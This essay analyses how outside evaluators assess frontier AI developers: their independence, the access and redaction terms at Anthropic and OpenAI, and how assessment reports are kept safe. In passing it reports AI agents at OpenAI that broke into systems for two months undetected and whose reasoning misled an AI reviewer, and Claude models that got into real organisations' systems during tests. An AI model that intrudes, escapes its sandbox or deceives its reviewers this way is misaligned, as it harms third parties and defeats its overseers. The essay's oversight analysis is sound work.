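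Accenture's staff will be embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with some of an employee's access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists their tasks as testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment (whether models behave as intended). The list doesn't include protecting model weights from theft. But a developer could easily hire a security assessor on the same terms, so the dispute over Accenture's independence matters for security assessments too.

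Accenture and Anthropic already had other business together. In December 2025 they formed a joint business group to bring Claude models to large companies, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. A harsh report could therefore cost Accenture more than its evaluation fee, and could make Claude harder for its consultants to recommend to clients.

On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. According to The Straits Times, they said frontier developers should not own or govern evaluators or do other significant business with them. They also opposed any payment that depends on what the evaluator finds.

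The letter would allow a developer to pay a flat fee. Accenture's difficulty is the joint business, which is hard to call insignificant. The old Gujarat system also suggests that the letter's payment rule is too weak by itself. An auditor paid a flat fee can still expect to lose next year's work if this year's report displeases the client, unless someone other than the client chooses the auditor.

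Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a narrower standard than the letter, calling for evaluators that hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, so it might meet this standard while failing the letter's. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the deal is non-exclusive and that Accenture will evaluate other developers. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on any one of them, but it would also have to keep more developers' secrets separate.

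### METR's money, and its size

Donors fund METR's risk assessments, and METR does not accept compensation for them. METR's *Featured Research* lists the review of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident among these assessments. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The Straits Times reports that METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

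David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among the critics who still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are harder to measure than a fee, and many qualified people will have them in a field this small. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, which would help readers judge a donor's influence but reveal little about friendships.

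METR also needs things that only the developers can provide. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free credits for running them. A developer that disliked a report could reduce this support, even if it had never paid METR. The developers also choose who evaluates them, a concern experts raised in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

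Another objection is that METR, which has placed six people inside Anthropic, is too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He said that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and that six evaluators would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In his experience, two auditors on a large security audit find real problems in the areas they reach but leave the rest unexamined.

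Krell is right about breadth, but six people can match a larger team's hours by staying longer. The nuclear inspection that Bradshaw described took 20 evaluators two weeks, or 40 person-weeks, which six people could match in under seven weeks. They could not bring 20 specialists' knowledge of areas such as networks, data centres and staff vetting. METR's six were also there to assess risks from AI, so a security visit would need other people as well.

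METR would probably have more trouble finding enough people whom both the developers and the public trust than finding money. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit of moderate depth costs $1 million or more. At that price, $71 million would pay for at most 71 audits, many times the number of frontier developers, though METR also has other projects to fund.

### Assessors can make a developer less secure

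An assessor who learns how to steal a developer's weights becomes a target too. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole an API key, a code that lets a program use a company's models. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. A developer had supplied the credits for free. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems.

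METR (2026) investigated with its security consultants and believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. The stolen key worked only for public models. But the thief kept using it for three weeks, and copying an assessment report would take only minutes.

METR takes precautions that a developer should expect from any assessor. METR (2026) explained in February that staff log in with a method designed to resist phishing, most services accept only approved devices, and researchers can read transcripts only from models they have permission to study. Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic also works separately from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

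If one assessor worked for the whole industry, a single break-in could expose every developer's report. Suppose each assessor has a 2% chance per year of a break-in that exposes all its reports. If one firm assesses five developers, there is a 2% chance that a thief gets all five reports. If five equally secure firms each assess one developer, the chance of losing at least one report rises to nearly 10%, but losing all five becomes extremely unlikely. The expected number of stolen reports is the same in both cases. A single firm could spend more on its defences, but holding five reports in one place would also attract more skilled thieves.

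The tests themselves can do damage, as when Claude models got into real organisations' systems. Tom's Guide reports that METR was investigating those incidents in October, and it would be premature to blame either the developer or an outside tester before that investigation is finished. METR's initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that its agents had hacked anyone. An agreement for a security visit should state who builds the test environment, who monitors traffic leaving it and who can shut it down. Otherwise the developer and the assessor may each assume that the other is responsible.

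### Licensing assessors, or making audits compulsory

Other industries use accredited auditors. In the United States, an accredited laboratory must test every toy intended for children aged 12 or under, and an accredited certifier must approve farms that want to label their products organic (*Outsider Oversight*, 2022). Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation for AI auditors, with separate endorsements for specialities. Security would need its own endorsement, because assessing security takes different skills from testing models.

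The Gujarat audits show that licensing auditors is not enough to ensure accurate reports. The auditors had the required degrees and certificates, and the regulator could revoke the certificates, yet false reports were common. The regulator had stopped trusting the audits, so its reviews of them were mostly a formality.

American financial auditors face stronger oversight. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit overseer that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and fines them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government approval of its standards and the power to revoke accreditation. Such a body could carry out the back-checks that developers have little reason to order themselves. But companies still choose and pay their financial auditors. A proposal to make them change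 auditors regularly failed, despite support from three former chairmen of the US financial regulator.

Compulsory audits would cover developers that refuse voluntary ones. The companies that signed the White House Accord pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge is voluntary. Compulsion does not make reports accurate, though, or ensure that every report is filed. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, yet in each year of the experiment roughly 30% of the plants in the sample filed no report. Some had closed or may not have been eligible, while others risked a penalty. A law that required AI developers to undergo security audits but let each one choose and pay its auditor would repeat the old Gujarat arrangement, and a security report is much harder to check than a pollution reading.

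## What AI developers agreed with outside assessors in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let outside researchers work in their offices under negotiated terms. Nearly all of these researchers came to study how AI models behave, not whether someone could steal the model weights. But a company that invites security assessors will have to negotiate the same things, including which systems they may see, which employees they may question and what they may publish. The terms are therefore the best evidence so far of how much a frontier developer will concede when no law forces it to.

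### The review of the Hugging Face break-in

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the July break-in, or at most 18 working days in total. They published their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August.

OpenAI dictated the terms of the outside assessment, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The newspaper also reports that the agents had been breaking into systems for two months without anyone realising. The assessment covered 26 June to 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, which is less than a third of that time. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the whole two months, but in less depth than the outsiders' 91-page report. The public therefore has only the company's account of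 most of the period, including weeks when an alert defender could have stopped the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

A month earlier, METR had set out what a thorough investigation of this kind would need. According to The Decoder's summary, researchers should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough version would also remove parts of the training data to see how they had influenced the behaviour. Nobody could do all of that in six days, but METR accepted that a narrower first investigation could get basic facts to the public sooner, and the August review fits that description.

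A short visit also makes it tempting to have AI models read the logs. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said his team's AI analysis used models similar to the ones under investigation, and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it. He called the analysis "very credulous". An intruder who leaves plausible explanations behind could similarly mislead a security assessor who uses AI to review months of logs.

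The short visit and narrow scope limited the review. OpenAI's right to remove material before publication seems to have mattered less. Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from redactions they point out in the text, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions.

According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI separately brought in CrowdStrike, a commercial security company, to validate key findings and help it decide which technology, policies and procedures to change. CrowdStrike advised the company on its defences, while METR and Redwood, which assessed its models, published under their own names.

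### What the companies promised in September

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

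Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later that month. OpenAI describes its commitment under the Accord as "independent assessments of our safety controls", in a post quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI's wording is much easier to satisfy than Altman's promise. A company could meet it with a two-week review of one control by people who never talk to an engineer. Critics can check whether assessors have "employee-like access" because people know roughly what a technology company's employees can do. Employees have a laptop, can read internal messages, and can ask a colleague a question without getting permission first.

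Reuters reported in October that both companies had privately sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters, in a story carried by CNA, that the information companies most want to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its own terms the next day.

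### What METR may see and publish at Anthropic

Anthropic gave the six people from METR company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, model architecture and material covered by lawyer-client confidentiality.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. If METR disagrees with a redaction, it can say so publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed content. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes these terms from the company's post. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch's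 reporting, gives the same three exceptions as examples of what Anthropic may have removed.

METR's right to dispute a redaction is valuable because a company that removes an embarrassing passage by claiming it describes architecture risks METR publicly saying that the claim is false. But METR can't show readers the passage, so they would have to decide whom to believe. METR would probably save such a statement for a serious case, since it has to keep working with the company.

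METR's terms are the most generous of three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may object publicly |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

In October, METR was the only assessor in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was in the first tier and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish when the review was finished.

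A security assessor could start at the lowest level in the same way. The company would learn whether the assessor keeps secrets, and the assessor would learn whether the company answers questions. Needing the company's approval would do little harm to a report meant for the developer's own engineers, but it would make an attestation worthless, because customers would know that the company can block bad ones and would show them only good ones.

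Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Both place outsiders inside the company, but a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to make changes. METR has no such power, and no law requires Anthropic to let it stay.

### The November report, and what Anthropic removed from it

METR's most revealing report so far came from a separate project, in which its staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The project ran from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published the results on 5 November. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a post by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that this work began well before the embedded evaluators and was separate from them. The October terms therefore don't explain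 what happened to this report.

Anthropic showed METR figures on several stages of training, the computing power each area used, test scores for internal models, its own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for future models, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of the report. METR also interviewed Anthropic staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that number. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

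Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate on the same kind of index was higher, at 1.9, because its access let it include models that Anthropic had not released. In informal polls on Slack, the company's internal messaging tool, Anthropic employees had also guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort. Someone outside the company who heard only the poll result might have taken it much more seriously.

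METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Confidential access allowed METR to warn the public that the published version was misleading without publishing the private one.

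Under the terms of this project, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on it, and METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered, so METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the missing material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis matters because METR's most worrying finding was that it saw no major obstacle to another year of progress.

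METR itself concluded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for questions this important, and that the report did not achieve what METR calls transparency about the evidence. The problem was worse because much of the missing evidence could support several interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to fit it together. A trustworthy summary might have been nearly as good as the data if the evidence had pointed clearly one way, but other experts would want to examine the evidence themselves when those who have seen all of it remain unsure.

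McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worry METR. The argument is reasonable, and it would apply more strongly to a security report, whose details could help attackers reach the model weights. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and a reader who can't see the removed passages can't tell how much each reason contributed.

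The case only partly tests whether Anthropic will allow unfavorable findings to be released. The finding about the August risk report was clearly unwelcome. The main finding was less unwelcome because the company was about to sell shares to the public, and some investors may like to hear that it is improving twice as fast as before.

### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research and Transluce study whether AI models deceive or disobey people, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI said that, depending on the evaluation, assessors would get such things as source code, saved versions of models from different points in training, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with its researchers and engineers.

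Apollo will send six people for four months, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary that quotes the terms. That is roughly 100 weeks of work, compared with fewer than four for the August review. Apollo will examine four claims that OpenAI would like to be able to make:

- Training did not give the models a reason to work against their developers' intentions.
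- Thorough testing does not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- If a model did reason about it, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

Apollo's access covers only these claims, and only the models and periods the two sides agree on. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, risk security or expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it looks bad. That promise is hard to enforce because an unflattering record of a training run will nearly always contain some intellectual property.

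OpenAI also chooses which employees may talk to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

Apollo can publish what approved employees say in a conversation only if it can establish the point independently or if OpenAI formally confirms it. (Apollo calls this confirmation an attestation, but it is separate from the signed statement at the end of an assessment.) If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

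There is a fair case for this rule. Engineers misremember things, and one person's casual remark can look like an admission by the company once it appears in a report. California had also just sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. A company facing such a suit will be careful about what its employees tell people who publish. The drawback is that companies are often most reluctant to confirm the remarks that matter most to an assessor.

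The nonprofit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI from early December, reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. It also provides the workspace and on-site devices. Transluce can ask for more access at any time, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

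Disagreements over access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee, which will receive the full findings without redactions. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but nobody outside OpenAI's own institutions makes the final decision.

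The most important restriction is that Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish any results about it. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Under these terms, if Transluce discovered that a similar prototype was misbehaving, it could tell the committee but not the public. METR's work at Anthropic shows that such a restriction can keep important information from the public, since unreleased models accounted for the difference between METR's estimate and the one Anthropic had published.

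OpenAI gave METR a narrower area to examine but more freedom to set its own priorities within it. METR will look for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it will also publish some of those findings. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

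| Project | People and time | Subject | What the developer controls in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face review at OpenAI | Three people, six days | Agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July | Redactions |
| METR's November report on Anthropic | About 11 weeks | How much AI speeds up research | Redaction of anything not public |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and practices | Redaction in narrow categories |
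| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models work against their developers | Redaction of confidential information; confirmation of what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redaction of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Critics compared these terms with what Altman had said in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She likened their position to that of an employee who has no Slack and may discuss company information only with approved coworkers.

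Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily invited credible assessors, but concluded that the terms did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI had linked the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning the September pledge, which he read as a sign that the company was retreating to the weaker promise. Transluce, which had reason to present its own agreement favourably, wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

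OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce's agreement gives some support to the expectation that relationships will deepen, because the two sides intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

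Ahmad may well be right about the depth of access, since few companies would show anyone unreleased models or raw records of a model's reasoning. But Altman promised the access of an employee, which includes breadth, and the critics have the stronger argument there. Anthropic's terms for METR come much closer to what both chief executives described.

OpenAI has a security reason to keep outsiders off Slack, since years of internal messages are likely to contain passwords, network details and unpublished methods. As a compromise, it could let assessors search the messages on a company machine in a supervised room and keep a record of each search. Assessors would still have far less access than employees, but they could find out what people had been worried about before the visit.

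### What these terms would mean for a security visit

None of these agreements, as the companies and the assessors describe them, includes an attempt to steal model weights or a check on who can copy them. METR's brief at Anthropic is the broadest because it covers incidents and practices. METR could presumably comment on a theft that happened during its stay, but its staff have the access of a risk assessment team, which is not the same as permission to break into the systems that store the weights. The four agreements at OpenAI concern alignment and safeguards.

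The agreements cover part of the newest security problem, the containment of a developer's own agents. Apollo will look for attempts at subversion during internal use, and METR will look for misbehaviour that the monitors missed. Either team might have noticed the July agents exchanging plans, but neither is assigned to check the sandbox for vulnerabilities, which is a security assessor's job.

Some of the terms would carry over easily to a security assessment. Anthropic's refusal to reveal its models' architecture would hardly hinder an assessor, who needs to know where the weights are and who can read them, not how the models work. Its exclusion of customers' data would cause more trouble, because an assessor who follows a real attacker's route may come across such data by accident, as the Cathedral researchers came across pay details at Anthropic. The agreement would have to specify what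 she does next, for example that she stops, copies nothing and tells her contact the same day.

Redactions would matter less in a security report than they did in METR's November report. The public was the main audience for the November report, so readers lost information with every passage Anthropic removed. With a security report, the developer could publish none of the findings and its engineers could still fix the problems.

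Limits on access would do much more damage. If the developer with the stray copy had used Apollo's terms, it would probably have left the forgotten storage system out of the agreed scope and the engineer who made the copy off the list of approved employees, since nobody remembered that he had anything to do with the weights. If he had heard about the visit and approached the assessor himself, she would have had to involve the company before he could tell her much, and he might have decided not to bother.

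## Who holds the report, and who may read it

Assessors can write up their findings in four layers, so that each reader gets only the detail they need. For example, an engineer deleting a stray copy of the model weights needs to know the name of the storage system, but a customer deciding whether to trust the developer does not. Each customer who knew it would be another person a thief could rob or bribe. One of the four layers, the management summary, is a few pages for the people who approve budgets and deadlines.

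| Layer | What it would contain in the example | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | The storage system, the account, the script, the missing alarm, and the evidence for each | The security team |
| Management summary | The fact that a copy of the weights sat outside the guarded cluster for eight months with no working alarm, plus the cost and date of the repair | The board and senior executives, and possibly a regulator |
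| Attestation | The date and scope of the visit, the attackers the assessors imitated, their conclusion, and whether the worst findings are still open | Customers, insurers, regulators and the interested public |
| Sector lesson | Advice to search for leftover copies after large experiments and set an alarm on bulk reads | Rival developers, and later the public |

The security team can also give each engineer one finding at a time instead of the whole report. The engineer who changes the leaked password doesn't need a finding about the data centre's doors.

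Brundage and colleagues would send full reports to the board and executives, which is probably too wide a distribution for a security report. Most directors can't use details such as the name of a script, and many read their board papers on a tablet at home, where the report is harder to protect. The board could receive a summary instead, but one written by the security team may understate that team's failings. It would be safer for the assessors to write the summary and for one technically able director to read the full report on the premises, then tell the rest of the board whether the summary is fair.

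It is harder to decide what a regulator should see, because an attestation may contain too little information for its purposes and the developer fears showing it the full report. A reasonable compromise is to give the regulator the summary and let its staff inspect particular findings at the developer's offices, much as American nuclear plants let their regulator read inspection results on site.

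Even an attestation can help a thief. If it lists two clusters and an office as the sites visited, the thief can work out that nobody examined the third cluster. But customers need to know the scope, or they'll assume it was wider than it was. Assessors should therefore describe the scope by function ("all systems that store weights") and leave out names and locations.

### How the risk grows with the number of copies

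Suppose every organisation that keeps a copy of the full report has a 1% chance per year of leaking it, through a break-in, a careless email or a dishonest employee. Suppose also that the leaks are independent, so that one holder's leak makes another's no more likely. Each holder then has a 99% chance of getting through a year without a leak. Three holders over three years have to get through nine such years between them, and the chance that they all do is 0.99 multiplied by itself nine times, or 91.4%. That leaves an 8.6% chance of at least one leak. In general:

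Chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.99^(holders × years)

| Holders | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| 12 | 11.4% | 30.4% |

A report can easily have twelve holders. The developer and the assessor each have a copy, and copies might also go to two subcontractors, a law firm, an insurer, the owner of a rented data centre, a regulator and four large customers.

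The 1% is invented, but the formula shows that shortening the time people keep the report helps as much as reducing the number of holders. Twelve holders who destroy their copies after one year create the same risk of a leak as three who keep theirs for four. A short list can also lose much of its benefit if one holder is careless. If one of the three holders has a 5% yearly chance of a leak and the others stay at 1%, the three-year risk rises from 8.6% to 19.3%.

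The independence assumption fails when holders use the same systems. If all twelve keep their copies on one file-sharing service, a single flaw in it could expose every copy. In the extreme case, each holder's entire 1% risk comes from the shared service, so the copies leak together or not at all. The three-year risk is then only 3%, and the formula greatly overstates it.

More often, though, a shared flaw adds to each holder's existing risk. If it adds another 1% a year, the three-year risk for three holders rises from 8.6% to 11.4%, and no holder can undo that increase by training its staff better. Leaks are also less independent because a thief who breaks into one holder's email can find out who else received the report.

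### The break-in at CISA

A flaw of this kind affected many organisations in January 2024. Attackers, including Chinese state hackers, were exploiting weaknesses in remote-access products made by Ivanti, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chemical Facilities Warned of Possible Data Exfiltration Following CISA Breach* (2024). Every organisation using those products was exposed at the same time, whatever its other defences.

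One of them was CISA, which had an Ivanti device connected to the online tool that chemical sites had used for their CFATS filings. In a letter to the affected companies, CISA (2024) explained that an intruder had installed a webshell on the device and used it several times over two days. A webshell is a small program that lets an outsider run commands through a web page.

CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool held much of what a full security report on an AI developer would contain. The *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* lists chemical sites' vulnerability assessments, which could include their physical and computer defences and the locations of these. It also lists the sites' security plans, which could describe barriers, alarms and how each site had dealt with its weaknesses. The tool also held personal details of people whom companies had submitted for checks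 against the terrorist watchlist.

The intruder broke into the Ivanti device that served as the tool's gateway, but CISA found no evidence that they got any further or copied any data out of the tool. CISA had encrypted all the information, and the intruder's kind of access did not reach the keys. It still warned companies that someone might have seen their filings, and it treated the break-in as a major incident because of the number of people and organisations at risk. The investigators worked for CISA and its parent department, and a careful intruder might have left few traces, but CISA's account of the encryption gives a specific reason to think that no one read the files, including the vulnerability assessments.

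The case also shows the risk of keeping files for too long. The letter went to companies that had filed information at any time from June 2007 to July 2023. The programme lapsed that July, six months before the break-in. By then nobody was using the filings to inspect sites, but a thief could still have used the ones that described fences and alarms. CISA may have had good reasons to keep them, since Congress could still have revived the programme.

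CISA discovered the intrusion on 26 January but did not send its letter to the owners of the information until 20 June, almost five months later. The press had known since March, when CISA confirmed that it had taken two systems offline, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities during January incident*. TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* (2024) reported that the letter was the first official disclosure. An AI developer in the owners' position would want to know the same day, to repair the weaknesses in the report before a thief could use them. Any agreement with an outside custodian should set a deadline for this warning in hours.

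### The insider at HackerOne

Encryption does little to prevent misuse by people whose job is to read the files. HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies, so its database contains reports of flaws that they may not have fixed yet. In 2022 one of its employees copied customers' vulnerability reports and sent them to the same customers under the alias "rzlr", hoping to collect rewards for flaws that other people had found.

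The HackerOne employee had access from 4 April to 23 June and contacted seven customers, according to The Stack (2022). On 22 June a customer complained about a report that seemed to duplicate an earlier one. HackerOne checked its access logs and found that only one employee had opened each of the reports in question, Vice reported. The company identified the likely culprit within 11 hours, cut off their access within a day and fired them a week later. A Twitter account using the same alias accused HackerOne of making baseless claims.

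Two common precautions did not help. The employee had passed HackerOne's background, criminal and reference checks, according to TechTarget's *HackerOne incident raises concerns for insider threats*. Limiting access to people who needed it did not keep the employee out, because the access was central to the person's daily work, according to HackerOne's co-founder Alex Rice.

The logs worked well, but only after the employee drew attention to the theft by writing to the victims. HackerOne found no evidence of other misuse. Andrew Braunberg, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that someone who passed the flaws to attackers might have been harder to catch. A spy who read an AI developer's report would have no reason to contact the developer, so someone would have to review the logs regularly rather than wait for a complaint.

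HackerOne also had several leaked reports to compare, which let it look for the one person who had opened them all. A developer has only one report per visit, so if it leaks after fifteen people have read it legitimately, the access log will leave all fifteen as suspects.

### Four possible custodians

The developer's engineers need a readable copy of the report to make the repairs, so the developer will always hold one. The remaining question is whether anyone else should too. Each possible custodian has different weaknesses.

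| Custodian | Who might steal the report | Who might leak it | Who might suppress it | Who might demand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | An intruder already in its network | Its staff, or visitors who remember what they read | Its own managers | Courts, and regulators with power over the developer |
| Assessor | Thieves who want several clients' reports | Staff who later work for a rival | The firm, if it wants next year's contract | Courts, possibly before the developer can object |
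| Government body | Foreign intelligence agencies | Officials, or another agency that receives a copy | Officials who would be embarrassed by it | Legislators, courts, other agencies, and the public through freedom-of-information requests |
| Independent trustee | Thieves who want several developers' reports | A small staff | The trustee, if the developers control its budget | Courts |

The report adds the least new risk if the developer holds it. An intruder who finds it there is already inside the company, although the report would still save them a long search. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the report on a machine that isn't connected to the network it describes. Developers are also likely to insist on holding the report. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders sometimes cannot repeat a company's model tests because the tests depend on infrastructure that the company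 cannot securely share, and a security report describes that kind of infrastructure in detail.

The drawback is that the developer controls everyone else's access. A regulator or insurer must ask for an appointment to read the report, and the developer can be slow to offer one. The agreement can limit this delay by naming these readers in advance and giving the developer a few days to admit them, but it is harder to stop a developer that wants to destroy the report.

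Assessors will want a copy of the report to defend their findings and prepare for the return visit, but they could do both with a copy kept at the developer's offices. They would find it harder to leave behind their working material, such as screenshots, captured passwords and the output of their testing tools. These can be more useful to a thief than the finished report, so an agreement that covers only the report would leave out some of the most dangerous material.

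A government body may have secure buildings and cleared staff, but it can still be breached. An intruder broke into a device at CISA, whose main business is computer security. An independent trustee avoids the conflict of interest of a government that is also a customer and regulator, but it would have to defend itself against the same states that want the model weights, which is expensive for an organisation with perhaps five files to guard. The developer is therefore the best place to keep the readable copy. A trustee becomes more attractive if it holds only something it can't read.

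### How airlines share their audits

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, centrally holds reports of airline safety audits and can release one only with the audited airline's permission. Its audit, the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), covers how an airline manages the safety of its operations. Airlines often sell seats on one another's flights and want to know that their partners are safe. One audit can serve all of an airline's partners. IATA lists over 450 registered airlines and says that sharing reports has made more than 6,400 other audits unnecessary.

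Under IATA's *IOSA Program Manual (IPM)* (2024), the airline owns its report and IATA is the custodian, keeping it in an online library. IATA's *IOSA Repository User Guide*, written for an earlier version of the library, describes how to request a report. The requester selects the airline, the purpose and the level of disclosure they want. The airline receives the request by email and approves or rejects it. If it approves, it decides how much the requester will see.

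IATA shares a report only with the airline's permission. Partners must also sign a non-disclosure agreement with IATA, which refuses any partner whose legal obligations could make the report public. Regulators that apply to IATA must also give a reason. An airline may itself give a copy to a regulator or court where the law requires it, but it must notify IATA. It may also show the report to someone informally, provided that no copy leaves its premises.

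This gives the airline a veto over who reads the report, but the airline can't use it to hide a failure to correct audit findings. IATA adds a new airline to its public registry only after checking that the airline has corrected every finding. It removes a registered airline whose audit is still open when its registration expires, unless there are extenuating circumstances. Partners can therefore see that something is wrong without learning what it is. A similar registry for AI developers would make attestations more useful, because customers would notice when a developer's name disappeared.

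A shared library of reports would be less useful to AI developers than to airlines. Airlines need one because hundreds of them want to read one another's reports. Frontier developers are few and compete with each other, so none should read a rival's full report. A central store would save them hardly any work and would put the details of all their weaknesses in one place. IATA also keeps each report and its working documents for at least two years, and keeps at least the three most recent reports on each airline. Old reports help partners see whether an airline is improving, but a security report needs a deadline for its destruction rather than a minimum time for keeping it.

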